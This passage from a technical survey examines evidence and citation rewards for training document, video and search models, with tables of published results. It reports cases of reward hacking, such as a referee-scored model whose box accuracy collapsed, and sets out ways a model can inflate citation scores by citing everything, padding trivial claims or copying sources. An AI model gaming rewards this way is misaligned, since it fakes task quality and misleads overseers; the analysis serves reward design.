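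A right answer with the right pages earns more than a right answer from the wrong page, which earns more than a wrong answer from the right pages. If the agent lists P12 and later realises that the year is wrong, it can't withdraw the page, because the score counts every page it ever listed. Loading P12 without listing it carries no penalty, which is sensible because an agent often has to read a page to find out that it is irrelevant.

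*MM-Doc-R1* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser reward for a similar agent, adding the answer score to the share of gold pages that the agent reads. This reward doesn't penalize reading extra pages, so an agent that opened all 60 pages of the pump report would get full credit for evidence.

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 9,019 trajectories from GPT-4o, using documents of more than ten pages. They then ran GRPO on 2,048 other questions, 70% of them of medium difficulty. The two comparison columns in the table below use the same base model without this training.

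| Test | Base model, all pages | Base model, five retrieved pages | Agent after fine-tuning | Agent after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUDE | 51.9 | 52.2 | 58.1 | 64.5 |
| SlideVQA | 55.2 | 62.9 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | 28.0 | 36.1 | 39.8 | 42.1 |
| LongDocURL | 32.9 | 37.8 | 53.0 | 56.3 |

On three of the four tests, the largest gains came from letting the model navigate and showing it how to do so, before any reward was used. GRPO then added 2.3 to 6.4 points. Zheng and colleagues report no run without the evidence part of the reward, so we can't tell how much of that gain came from rewarding evidence rather than answers. Their ablations remove parts of the agent instead. Removing the thumbnails, for example, lowered the fine-tuned agent's score on MMLongBench-Doc by 4.9 points.

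On that test, the agent's page lists had an F1 of 49.7, compared with 30.9 for the pages retrieved for the base model. The comparison favors the agent because it could leave a page off its list after reading it, while the base model's score included every retrieved page.

The agent recognised only 45.7% of the questions that the document doesn't answer, compared with 70.4% for the base model with retrieved pages. The base model may just decline to answer more often, but the evidence reward doesn't help the agent here. When the gold set is empty, no list can score above 0, so the agent gains nothing by correctly listing no pages. DocR1's formula also sets the score to 0 when both sets are empty. Setting it to 1 instead would fix this.

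### Times and boxes in video

In *Open-o3-Video*, Meng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to write an object's name, a bounding box and a timestamp into its reasoning whenever it relies on something in the video. The reward is the sum of separate scores for the answer, the times, the boxes and the format.

The time score depends on the kind of label. If the gold evidence is an interval, the score is the share of the model's timestamps that fall inside it. If the gold evidence is one or more single moments, a timestamp earns more the closer it comes. For $M$ timestamps, with $\Delta_m$ as the distance in seconds from timestamp $m$ to the nearest gold moment, the score is

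$$r_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta_m^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The parameter $\sigma$ sets the tolerance. Meng and colleagues start it at 4 and lower it to 1 during training.

| Timestamp off by | Score at σ = 4 | Score at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| 2 seconds | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| 3 seconds | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| 5 seconds | 0.46 | 0.000004 |

The box score is harder to define because a box only makes sense on a particular frame. Suppose the gold evidence is a box around the engineer at 31:20, and the engineer stays in the same chair throughout the meeting. A box around the same chair at 12:00 would overlap the gold box almost perfectly while pointing to a different remark. Meng and colleagues therefore count a box only if its timestamp is within three seconds of a gold moment:

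$$r_s = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\Delta_m \le 3]\;v_m$$

Here $v_m$ is the highest IoU between any box the model drew at that timestamp and any gold box on the nearest gold frame.

Early in training, this gate can prevent the model from learning where to draw boxes, because every box scores 0 if the model's timestamps are usually five or more seconds off. The wide tolerance at the start solves this, because moving a timestamp from five seconds off to three raises the time score from 0.46 to 0.75 and allows the boxes to earn a score. If the tolerance stayed wide, a timestamp two seconds off would already earn 0.88, so the model would gain little reward from further improvement.

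Both changes helped a little. On V-STAR, a test with questions about what happens in a video, when and where, the full method had a combined score of 33.7. It scored 33.0 without the narrowing tolerance and 32.3 without the gate.

The formulas leave two loopholes. The time score averages over the moments that the model names, so correctly naming only one of two necessary moments earns full marks. The box score takes the best box on each frame, so drawing extra boxes can raise the score but never lower it. The trained model averaged 1.37 timestamps and 1.15 boxes per answer on 150 questions, so it did not exploit the second loophole. It may still have exploited the first, because a model that stops after one good moment would also give few timestamps.

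No existing dataset gave times, boxes and reasoning together, so Meng and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to annotate 5,900 new examples. Each has a question, an answer, up to five key frames, and boxes around one to three objects in each frame. The newly annotated clips from temporal datasets last between ten seconds and three minutes. The researchers deleted boxes that covered more than 80% of the frame. They then gave each cropped box to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, asked whether it contained the named object, and kept only the examples that passed. With existing data added, they had about 30,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 36,000 for reinforcement learning.

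In training, the model receives 16 evenly spaced frames plus the annotated key frames, each labeled with its time. The key frames are therefore always in its input, which won't be true in a real search. They also break the even spacing, so a model might learn to pick them out by their irregular timing. The V-STAR results can't depend on this shortcut, because the test uses only evenly spaced frames. Sixteen frames would be too few for the pump meeting. The model also receives no sound, so a box around the engineer would identify the speaker but not what he says.

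Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's combined V-STAR score from 19.3 to 33.7, but much of the improvement did not depend on evidence in the reasoning. Meng and colleagues also trained a version that reasons in plain text, with no timestamps or boxes in its example answers and no reward for them. On V-STAR's other combined score, which uses a geometric mean, the base model scored 22.4, the plain-text version 41.0 and the full version 46.6, so more than three quarters of the gain came without the evidence rewards. The plain-text version presumably still learned to locate things, since some training questions ask for a time or a box as the answer.

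The low starting point also exaggerates the gain. Among the newer Qwen3-VL models, the untrained 4B version answered 59.6% of the "what" questions correctly, while the 8B and 32B versions answered 42.9% and 47.5%. Larger models from the same family should not do that much worse, so some untrained models probably lose points for the form of their answers. After training, all three scored between 59.7% and 64.6%.

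To test whether the model's answers depended on the moments it cited, Meng and colleagues deleted the two frames closest to each cited timestamp and asked 150 questions again. The model got four more wrong, compared with one more when they deleted random frames. That difference is too small to be strong evidence. The time and box rewards don't require answers to depend on the cited moments, whereas rewards based on shuffling the frames are meant to ensure that they do.

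### Better timing without better answers

Sports broadcasts are a closer match for the pump meeting, because a full game lasts about 50 minutes and the decisive moments are short. *Towards Temporal Compositional Reasoning in Long-Form Sports Videos* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces more than 14,000 questions about such videos, with a time or interval for each reasoning step. Its time reward has two parts. The first is the share of the model's reasoning steps that mention a time. The second scores the model's best match for each gold time or interval, using IoU when both are intervals, and averages the scores.

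Because this average runs over the gold moments, a model that finds only one of two gold moments scores at most a half. This closes one of the loopholes in Open-o3-Video but opens another, since extra intervals don't lower the score. For V7, a response that named 31:00 to 32:00 and nine other minutes of the pump meeting would get the same matching score as one that named only 31:00 to 32:00. Averaging over the gold moments measures only recall, so a reward also needs an average over the model's moments to measure precision, just as the F-score combines both for pages.

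Cao and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Training | Right answers | Explicit times given | Mean IoU with gold times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 12.0% | 0.26 |
| None, but the prompt asks for times | 19.5% | 91.8% | 0.12 |
| GRPO without time reward | 26.7% | 13.1% | 0.31 |
| GRPO with time reward | 27.3% | 95.8% | 0.58 |

When the model was only asked for times, it gave mostly wrong ones, and its answers got worse. The time reward nearly doubled the overlap with the gold intervals but raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. Gao and Marttinen saw the same pattern in text, where a reward for evidence improved the search much more than the answers. Such a reward is still worthwhile if people will check the cited moments, but not as a way to make answers much more accurate.

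Part of the improvement also came from a clock that Cao and colleagues printed in the corner of every frame. Without it, the trained model answered 26.1% of the questions correctly instead of 27.3%.

### A judge instead of overlap

In *SER*, Xia, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose a Semantic Evidence Reward (SER), in which a second model, the referee, judges the marked content. They argue that overlap with one gold box is the wrong target because several frames or objects can support the same answer, and a box that is slightly off may still contain the evidence.

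The trained model again states an object, a box and a time. For each of these claims, the program picks the nearest video frame that the model received and gives the referee two pictures, the whole frame with the box drawn on it and the cropped contents of the box. The referee also gets the question, the reference answer and the model's response. It gives one score for relevance, $r_i$, and one for how tightly the box fits the named object, $\ell_i$, both between 0 and 1. The reward averages over the claims it checks, at most three per response:

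$$R_{\text{SER}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}\omega_i\,r_i\,\ell_i$$

Multiplying the scores gives a low reward both to a tight box around something irrelevant and to a huge box that happens to include the evidence. The factor $\omega_i$ lowers the reward as the stated time gets further from the frame.

SER's biggest advantage is that it needs only videos, questions and answers for training, with no gold boxes or times. It can also reward valid evidence that an annotator would have missed. The table compares results on V-STAR for models that all start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

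| Training | Right answers | Time IoU | Box IoU, time given first | Box IoU, box given first | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 15.4 | 17.0 | 2.5 | 19.3 |
| Open-o3-Video | 61.0 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 6.0 | 33.7 |
| SER set-up without the referee's scores | 60.0 | 26.3 | 12.4 | 2.8 | 31.2 |
| SER | 61.6 | 27.9 | 30.7 | 5.1 | 35.7 |

The referee's scores helped most with boxes, raising that result from 12.4 to 30.7, and raised the results for answers and times by less than two points. SER also scored higher than Open-o3-Video in every column but one. The two methods used different training data and different versions of reinforcement learning, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of replacing IoU with a referee.

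Xia and colleagues also had three people rate 750 examples. The referee's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.71, compared with only 0.17 for IoU. They take this as evidence that overlap is a poor measure of whether a region supports an answer. But the box scores on V-STAR, where SER made its largest gain, are IoU scores, so the argument weakens that result.

A referee introduces errors that a gold box does not. Showing it the reference answer makes judging easier, but also biases it toward anything that looks like the answer. Suppose the same method scored report pages, and a response gave a crop from P12. The referee is given the reference answer, 10, and the crop shows 10 beside the words "in service". Unless the referee takes into account the year elsewhere on the page, it would probably call the crop relevant. IoU against a gold box on P37 would give this response 0.

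The referee also judges one frame at a time, without sound. A box around the engineer at 31:20 points to the right place, but the crop shows only a person at a table. The factor $\omega_i$ doesn't help, because it measures the distance to the nearest frame, not to the moment of the remark. A wrong timestamp of 12:00 therefore incurs no penalty from $\omega_i$ if there is a frame at 12:00. The reward can detect a wrong moment only from what is visible in that frame.

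The trained model can also learn to get higher scores from the referee without getting better at the task. When Xia and colleagues doubled the weight of the referee's scores and kept the answer weight at 1, the box IoU on V-STAR fell from 18.5 to 0.5, far below the 12.4 reached without any referee scores. They describe this as reward hacking. Doubling the answer weight instead of the referee weight raised the box IoU to 30.7. The correlation of 0.71 between the referee and people on sampled responses therefore gives limited reassurance, because training favors responses that the referee scores highly, including some that people would rate poorly. Xia and colleagues also chose the best weights by comparing results on V-STAR itself, which probably makes the final score a little too high.

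The referee also takes time to run. With four responses per question and up to three claims per response, it may have to judge twelve claims per question at every training step, while IoU takes a few arithmetic operations. A mixed approach would use IoU where gold boxes exist and a referee only where the model points somewhere else. Human checks on a sample could show whether the two have started to diverge.

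### What the labels cost

Finer locations take more work to label. In the pump case, one number identifies P37, a start and end time locate the remark, and four coordinates locate the table row. Tracking the engineer through the half minute at one frame per second would take 30 boxes, or 120 coordinates.

| Location | Who drafted the labels | Who checked them | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
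| Pages (Xiong and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | The same model, through its answer | A wrong page that gives the right answer |
| Times (Cao and colleagues) | A model, using experts' question templates | Annotators, then sports experts | Unclear start and end |
| Boxes at a time (Meng and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from the cropped boxes | Loose edges, or other valid objects left out |

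Page labels are the easiest to get, partly because several document datasets already include them. Their errors tend to be pages wrongly included or left out. To allow for pages missing from the gold lists, Zheng and colleagues kept GPT-4o trajectories that included no gold pages if a judge model found that the pages they did include supported the answer.

Annotators can agree on an event and still disagree about when it starts and ends. Suppose one person marks 30 seconds for the engineer's remark, and another starts two seconds earlier and ends two seconds later. The IoU of their labels is 30/34, or 0.88. For a three-second shot, the same disagreement gives 3/7, or 0.43, so a model that copied one annotator perfectly would score less than half against the other's label. This is a good reason to score short events by their distance from a moment, as Meng and colleagues do, and to keep IoU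 for longer ones.

Boxes have the same weakness in two dimensions, and the automatic checks don't address it. Asking a model whether a crop shows a pump will catch a box around the wrong object, but not a box that is twice as tall as it should be. The filters are also wasteful, keeping 2,000 of the 3,000 captioned videos that Meng and colleagues had annotated from one source.

Labels need to be only fine enough to separate the evidence from the distractors. For the pump question, page and segment numbers already separate it from P12 and I4, so boxes and exact times would only add labeling work. Boxes are worth drawing when a plausible wrong number is on the same page as the right one, and exact times are worth marking when a speaker gives two different figures within the same five minutes.

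## Whether a citation supports its claim

A location reward checks whether the model named the right items, but not whether it attached each one to the right sentence. A response can correctly list P37 and V7 but swap them, citing V7 for the number of installed pumps and P37 for the two that the crew removed. A reader who follows either citation will not find the claim there.

A citation supports a claim if the cited material establishes the claim by itself. This is stricter than being on the same topic, and it doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. For the false claim below, suppose a misprint on P8 gives the number of installed pumps as 21.

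| Claim and citation | Source on topic | Source supports claim | Claim true |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Twelve pumps were installed [P37]." | yes | yes | yes |
| "Two were out from November [P37]." | yes | no | yes |
| "Twenty-one pumps were installed [P8]." | yes | yes | no |

A citation can also match the listed correct source without supporting the claim. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to find the paper behind a missing citation in a scientific text. The reward is 1 if the model selects the paper the author cited and 0 otherwise. Training with GRPO on 350 passages raised a four-billion-parameter model's score from 49.4% to 59.8% on 299 test passages. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the paper supports the passage, so if the author cited one that doesn't, the model gets 1 for repeating the mistake and 0 for finding a better source. Choi and colleagues therefore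 check support in a separate step.

The "taken by itself" condition goes back to Rashkin and colleagues' "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) framework, which tests whether a statement is true based solely on the sources it names. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) built an automatic test on this idea in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Their benchmark, ALCE, has 3,000 questions from three datasets: ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), QAMPARI (questions whose answer is a list) and ELI5 (how and why questions from Reddit). A system retrieves 100-word passages, writes an answer and cites up to three passages per sentence.

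### Precision, recall and F1

Let $C_i$ be the set of passages that a response cites for its statement $s_i$. A verifier computes $\phi(\text{text}, s_i)$, which is 1 if the text entails the statement, meaning that the statement follows from it, and 0 if not. ALCE defines the citation recall of one statement as

$$r_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } C_i \neq \emptyset \text{ and } \phi(C_i, s_i) = 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

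where the verifier reads all the passages in $C_i$ joined together. The recall of the response is the average over its statements.

Precision looks at each citation $c$ in turn. A citation is irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the remaining citations support the statement without it:

$$\phi(c, s_i) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1$$

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The precision of the response is the average score of its citations. Later work, such as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), combines precision and recall in an F1 score, as some rewards for evidence lists do: $F_1 = 2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$.

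Suppose a model answers the pump question with "Twelve pumps were installed [P37][P12]. Two were out from November [P37]." The table on P37 establishes the first sentence, so that sentence's recall is 1. P37 doesn't mention November, so the second sentence's recall is 0, and the average recall is 1/2. Precision is the average score of the three citations. The first citation of P37 scores 1 because P37 is enough to support the sentence by itself. P12 scores 0 because it gives a figure for pumps in service in 2023, which does not establish how many were installed, and P37 suffices without it. The second citation of P37 scores 0 because its sentence lacks support. Precision is therefore 1/3, and F1 is 0.4.

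| Citations for first sentence | Citations for second sentence | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P37, P12 | P37 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| P37 | P37 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| P37, P12 | V7 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.8 |
| P37 | V7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even with perfect citations, the response never states that ten pumps were in service, so its final-answer reward is 0.

### How a citation checker works

The checker first splits the response into claims. ALCE splits at sentence boundaries, so it can mark a valid citation as irrelevant when a sentence makes two claims. Suppose the maintenance log on P51 lists the 12 installed pumps as well as the two removals, and a response says "Twelve pumps were installed and two were out from November [P51][V7]." P51 supports the whole sentence and V7 supports only the second claim, so ALCE marks V7 as irrelevant. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes this error and avoids it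 by parsing each sentence into atomic claims, which make one assertion each. V7 then counts as support for the second claim.

Next, the checker restores the context that each claim lost in the split. "Two were out from November" doesn't specify what there were two of or which year, and a verifier that reads only those words might accept a page about two vans. The checker has to rewrite the claim as "Two of the plant's pumps were out of service from November 2024." A wrong guess, such as 2023, would make a good citation fail. The cited text needs context too. ALCE puts each passage's title in front of it, and a table row would need its column headings.

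The checker then fetches the cited text. A citation number that matches nothing fails immediately. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains models to write research reports and rewards the share of cited numbers that lead to a stored snippet. Short sources are easier for both people and programs to check. *ALiiCE* warns that several passages joined together can exceed the verifier's context length, which cuts off evidence.

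Once the verifier has the claim and the cited text, it judges whether the text entails the claim. ALCE uses TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. According to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), researchers have since begun to use general language models as judges instead.

If a claim passes, the checker finally tests whether each citation is necessary by judging whether that citation supports the claim alone, then whether the others support it without that citation. A sentence with three citations can need seven judgments: one for the full set, three for the single passages and three for the pairs. The running example needs only four. In training, multiply the number of judgments per sentence by the number of sentences in each response and the number of responses in each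 group.

### Claims that are hard to check

Some claims follow only from two sources together. For example, neither source cited in "Ten pumps were in service at the end of 2024 [P37][V7]" gives the number 10. ALCE handles such claims correctly in principle, because the verifier reads both sources together and removing either one leaves the claim unsupported. But the verifier has to subtract to get 10, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their questions do not cover mathematical or multi-step reasoning.

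Misreading one citation can reverse the scores of all three. Suppose the response cites P37, V7 and P12 for this claim. A correct verifier accepts P37 and V7 and marks P12 as irrelevant, for a precision of 2/3. If the verifier overlooks the year on P12, it concludes that P12 supports the claim by itself. Neither P37 nor V7 does so by itself, and neither is needed once P12 is accepted, so the verifier marks both as irrelevant. Precision falls to 1/3, and only P12, the incorrect citation, earns credit.

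Other sentences are only partly supported, such as "Twelve pumps were installed and two were out from November [P37]." ALCE gives this sentence 0, the same score as a fabricated claim. Gao and colleagues tried using ChatGPT to recognise partial support, with poor results. *DR Tulu* has a language model grade each claim as fully supported (1), partially supported (0.5) or not supported (0). The half mark is fairer to the first example, but "Twelve pumps were installed and all were running [P37]" would get it too, although its second half is false. Splitting either sentence into atomic claims also gives an average of 0.5, but it shows which half failed.

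Negative claims fit these definitions badly. No single page establishes that "The report does not mention any pump failures" unless it explicitly rules failures out. ALCE gives the claim 0 if it has no citation. Citing all 60 pages would supply the right evidence, but the precision test would then depend on whether 59 pages establish what the sixtieth contains. A more sensible check searches the whole report for a counterexample, since one page that mentions a failure refutes the claim. The reliability of this check depends on the quality of the search, and the claim's scope has to match what the program searched. For example, a search of the report can't establish that nobody mentioned a failure in the meeting.

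### How often verifiers are wrong

Gao and colleagues compared TRUE with human judgments on answers to 200 questions. Its judgments matched human ones 85.1% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a sentence, and 77.6% of the time on individual citations. When TRUE marked a citation as irrelevant, people agreed only 66.1% of the time, largely because TRUE can't recognise partial support. A precision reward based on TRUE would therefore penalise many useful citations.

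Language models make their own errors. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight of them on 624 pairs of claims and web sources. They had inserted factual errors and misleading sources into many of the claims, so only 18.4% of the pairs were properly supported. Six language models proposed the reference labels, and a person reviewed every one. F1 here measures how well a judge identifies the good citations.

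| Judge | Relative cost | F1 for relevance | F1 for support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.851 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.823 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.908 | 0.710 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.888 | 0.671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.746 | 0.708 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.819 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.700 | 0.726 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.866 | 0.750 |

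The differences in support scores are within the margin of error, so a trainer gains little by paying 23 times as much for Claude Opus 4.6 as for GPT-5-mini. Even the best-scoring judge makes many mistakes. About 115 of the 624 pairs were good. If a judge with an F1 of 0.75 wrongly accepts as many citations as it wrongly rejects, it accepts 86 good ones, rejects 29 good ones and accepts 29 bad ones, so a quarter of those it accepts are bad. That share would be lower in ordinary text, where good citations are more common.

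Two judges with the same F1 can train a model differently, because one may be too lenient and the other too strict. Leung and colleagues found large differences of this kind. A strict judge withholds credit from good citations, which slows learning. A lenient judge is more dangerous, since the model can learn which unsupported claims the judge accepts. Relevance and support were also hard to distinguish. The relevance labels proposed by different models differed most often when a source was on topic but the claim was factually wrong.

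### Turning support into a reward

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, trained a model directly on ALCE's measures. They add 0.2 for each key fact the answer includes, each sentence its citations support, and each relevant citation. They subtract 0.2 for each key fact it omits, each sentence its citations don't support, and each irrelevant citation. In the pump example, the missing answer subtracts 0.2, the two sentences cancel out, and the three citations sum to −0.2, for a total of −0.4.

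Each reward also goes at the end of the text it scores. The reward for a citation goes to its closing bracket, the reward for a sentence to its last token, and the reward for correctness to the end of the response. The model can therefore learn that citing P37 was right in the first sentence and wrong in the second. Under GRPO as described earlier, every token in the response would share one advantage.

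Huang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers, then compared the separate rewards with a single total for the whole response. They also tried rejection sampling, which builds each response sentence by sentence, keeps the continuations with the highest reward, and fine-tunes the model on the best result.

| Training after imitation | ASQA: correct | ASQA: recall | ASQA: precision | ELI5: correct | ELI5: recall | ELI5: precision |
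|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 74.8 | 68.0 | 12.0 | 49.7 | 45.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, one total | 34.3 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 11.5 | 51.8 | 49.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, separate rewards | 36.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 11.6 | 51.3 | 51.1 |
| Rejection sampling, then reinforcement learning, separate rewards | 40.1 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 11.5 | 60.9 | 60.2 |

With reinforcement learning alone, using separate rewards instead of a single total improved precision by about two points and hardly changed recall. Most of the improvement came from adding rejection sampling. On ELI5, citations improved by 11 to 15 points while correctness fell slightly.

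These figures probably overstate the improvement, because TRUE supplied the citation rewards and then scored the results. An experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests how large the overstatement might be. They sampled four ChatGPT answers per question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. On ASQA, this raised automatic recall by 8.6 points but human-judged recall by only 4.6. On ELI5, the two gains were closer, at 10.2 and 8.9 points.

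Huang and colleagues also tested their model on ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions that they had not used in training. The training raised the share of sentences supported by their citations from 51.3% to 66.1%, but barely changed the share of claims that were factual, which went from 83.5% to 83.8%.

*C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) improves citations without a reward, using supervised fine-tuning and a change to how the model represents a citation. A marker such as "[3]" usually has no connection to the content of the third document. C2-Cite makes each marker a single token whose numerical representation is the average of the document's token representations. A small classifier decides whether the next token should be a citation. If so, the model picks the document whose representation best matches the current context. Additional loss terms train these choices and strengthen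 attention to earlier citations.

| Training of Llama3-8B | Citation F1, average of three ALCE datasets | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 35.3 | 22.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 32.8 | 22.1 |
| FRONT, an earlier method | 50.3 | 20.7 |
| C2-Cite | 53.2 | 24.3 |

The same data gave 20 points more with the new representation, so much of the difficulty may lie in connecting numbers to documents. The method teaches the model to imitate the citations in its examples, and no step checks whether those citations support the text. Yu, Bai and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning produced less accurate answers when the examples contained citations. They suggest that the citation markers disrupt writing habits learned in pretraining.

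### A checklist for search agents

The most developed support reward among these methods is for agents that search the web. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to break each training question into simple statements with blanks, called rubrics. For the pump case, the question would have to spell out its steps, for example by asking how many pumps remained in service after subtracting those taken out in November from those installed. The rubrics could then be "E1 pumps were installed", "E2 pumps were taken out in November" and "E0 pumps, which is E1 minus E2, remained in service."

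A judge model reads the response and fills in the blanks. It then checks whether the cited pages support each completed statement. Finally, a program keeps only the statements that connect to the final answer through shared blanks. The rubric reward $R_r$ is the share of all rubrics that pass these checks. The total reward for a response is

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{ans}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{ans}}\,\hat{R}_r$$

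where $R_{\text{ans}}$ is the final-answer reward, $\hat{R}_r$ is the rubric reward divided by the highest in the group, and $\alpha$ is 0.3.

A response that combines P37 and V7 fills in all three statements and receives a reward of 1. A response that takes 10 from P12 never gives the number installed or removed, so it satisfies no rubric and receives 0.7. In a group with one response of each kind and six wrong answers, the first has an advantage of 2.10 and the second has 1.30. A final-answer reward would give both an advantage of 1.73.

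Zhang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with a limit of 64,000 tokens and tested them at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The table shows averages across their four web-search benchmarks.

| Model and context at test | Fine-tuned only | Answer-only GRPO | With rubric reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, 64,000 tokens | 22.8 | 27.8 | 32.8 |
| 4B, 128,000 tokens | 30.3 | 28.7 | 36.6 |
| 30B, 64,000 tokens | 29.3 | 35.6 | 38.2 |
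| 30B, 128,000 tokens | 37.6 | 37.0 | 43.0 |

At the longer length, answer-only training made both models slightly worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, and the agents' citations are consistent with that. On questions that all the 30B agents could solve, the fine-tuned agent satisfied an average of 6.2 out of 10.1 rubrics with cited support. Answer-only training lowered this to 5.3, and the rubric reward raised it to 6.6. This is some of the better evidence that rewarding only the final answer can weaken the cited support for a model's answers.

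The judge agreed with people on 95.1% of 164 support decisions, much better than the results on Leung and colleagues' adversarial claims. But the sample covers only ten responses, all from before reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether the trained agents found ways to mislead the judge.

The judge also reads all the cited pages together, so this reward does not check which citation belongs to which claim. A response that swapped P37 and V7 would still satisfy every rubric, but ALCE would give it a recall of 0 on the first two claims. The method also requires questions that include their own steps, and many real questions don't.

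### How a model can exploit the score

A model can raise its citation score without giving a better answer. The table shows three ways to do this in the running example, assuming only P37 supports the first sentence and only V7 supports the second.

| Response | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.4 |
| Cites all 80 items after each sentence | 1 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
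| Adds eight trivial claims, each with a good citation | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Copies the table row and the engineer's words, with correct citations | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As with lists of passages, a precision term removes the benefit of citing everything. In Huang and colleagues' training, precision rose along with recall, so the model did not resort to citing everything. A cap on the number of citations requires less computation because it needs no extra judgments. Zhang and colleagues' reward has no precision term, so they count at most 20 web pages per response. Their 30B agent cited an average of 3.8 pages before training and 4.3 after, far below the cap, but they did not test the reward without a cap.

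Trivial claims are harder to prevent because they do have support. "The report covers pumps [P1]" is correctly cited. Under *DR Tulu*'s rule, a claim that needs no citation scores 1 without one, so "Pumps move water" could earn credit with no source. Deciding in advance what the answer must contain helps prevent such claims. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for key facts, the model's recall of correct answers on QAMPARI fell from 17.5 to 12.6. A model can also leave out difficult items so that only easily supported claims remain.

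Zhang and colleagues' rubrics are a stronger defence because the question determines the number of statements, so padding can't increase the score. The rubrics also require statements to connect to the answer. Without this requirement, the 4B agent learned to satisfy isolated statements with facts unrelated to its answer, and its average at 128,000 tokens fell from 36.6 to 31.9.

Copying a passage is the most direct way to exploit the definition of support, since every passage entails itself. Gao and colleagues tested this by submitting the top retrieved passage as the answer to each ASQA question, with a citation to itself. The copied passages scored 99.4 for both citation precision and recall, while ChatGPT with an ordinary prompt scored about 73. They scored only 20.8 for fluency, against ChatGPT's 66.6, but their correctness was only five points below ChatGPT's 40.4. Copying just the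 first two sentences solved the fluency problem and still scored 98.7 for citations, but correctness dropped to 18.9.

A correctness reward therefore catches short copies better than long ones, and it doesn't eliminate copying. Huang and colleagues noticed that even with that reward, their model's answers followed the sources' wording more closely after training. Close copying is harmless if the answer is complete, and it may even reduce errors, since 12 of the 19 citation errors implied by their percentages for 30 responses came from misinterpreting passages. Copying is a problem when the model quotes P37 and V7 but stops before subtracting. Giving credit for support only when the final answer is right deals with this case. When Zhang and colleagues gave rubric rewards to wrong answers as well, the 4B agent's average fell to 27.1, below the 28.7 from answer-only training. But in Chen and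 colleagues' earlier experiments with passage lists, a small credit for wrong answers had worked better, so the best amount seems to depend on the reward.

Agents that load only part of a collection can also cite a passage they never opened. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reward would score such citations lower. In logged responses from a search agent, it replaced a citation with another real passage that the agent had not retrieved. The original reward already had a small penalty for this, but in 6.7% of 593 cases the best of up to eight replacements scored at least as well as the unaltered response. A larger penalty reduced the rate to zero. Adding several more penalties raised it to 3.4%, because a replacement could trigger one penalty while avoiding another.

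The benefit in training is less certain. With the larger penalty, citation precision was 2.0 points higher and recall of the supporting passages was 1.5 points higher than in a matched run. But the violation occurred in only 18 of 58,368 training responses, the trained model did not commit it less often, and each version was run only once, so the gains may have little to do with the penalty. The check is still worth including because it only compares two lists of passage numbers, but a passage the agent opened can just as easily fail to support the claim.

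## Citing images, pages, video and audio

A citation to text can be a single number, because the reader only needs to check the passage with that number. A cross-modal citation, which links a written claim to a source in another form, needs to be more specific. The engineer's remark in V7 is in the soundtrack, while the picture for the same half minute shows only a person at a table. "Two were out from November (audio, 31:10–31:40)" is therefore a good citation, but changing "audio" to "visual" would make it a bad one, because the picture doesn't support the claim.

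The verifier also has to change. TRUE, the verifier in ALCE, takes only text as input, so it can't check whether a photograph or a recording supports a claim. One solution is to convert the source into a transcript or caption, but then a mistake in the conversion can change the verdict. If the transcript has "one" where the engineer said "two", a correct citation fails. Another solution is to use a verifier that takes the image, video or audio directly.

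### Figures and tables in research papers

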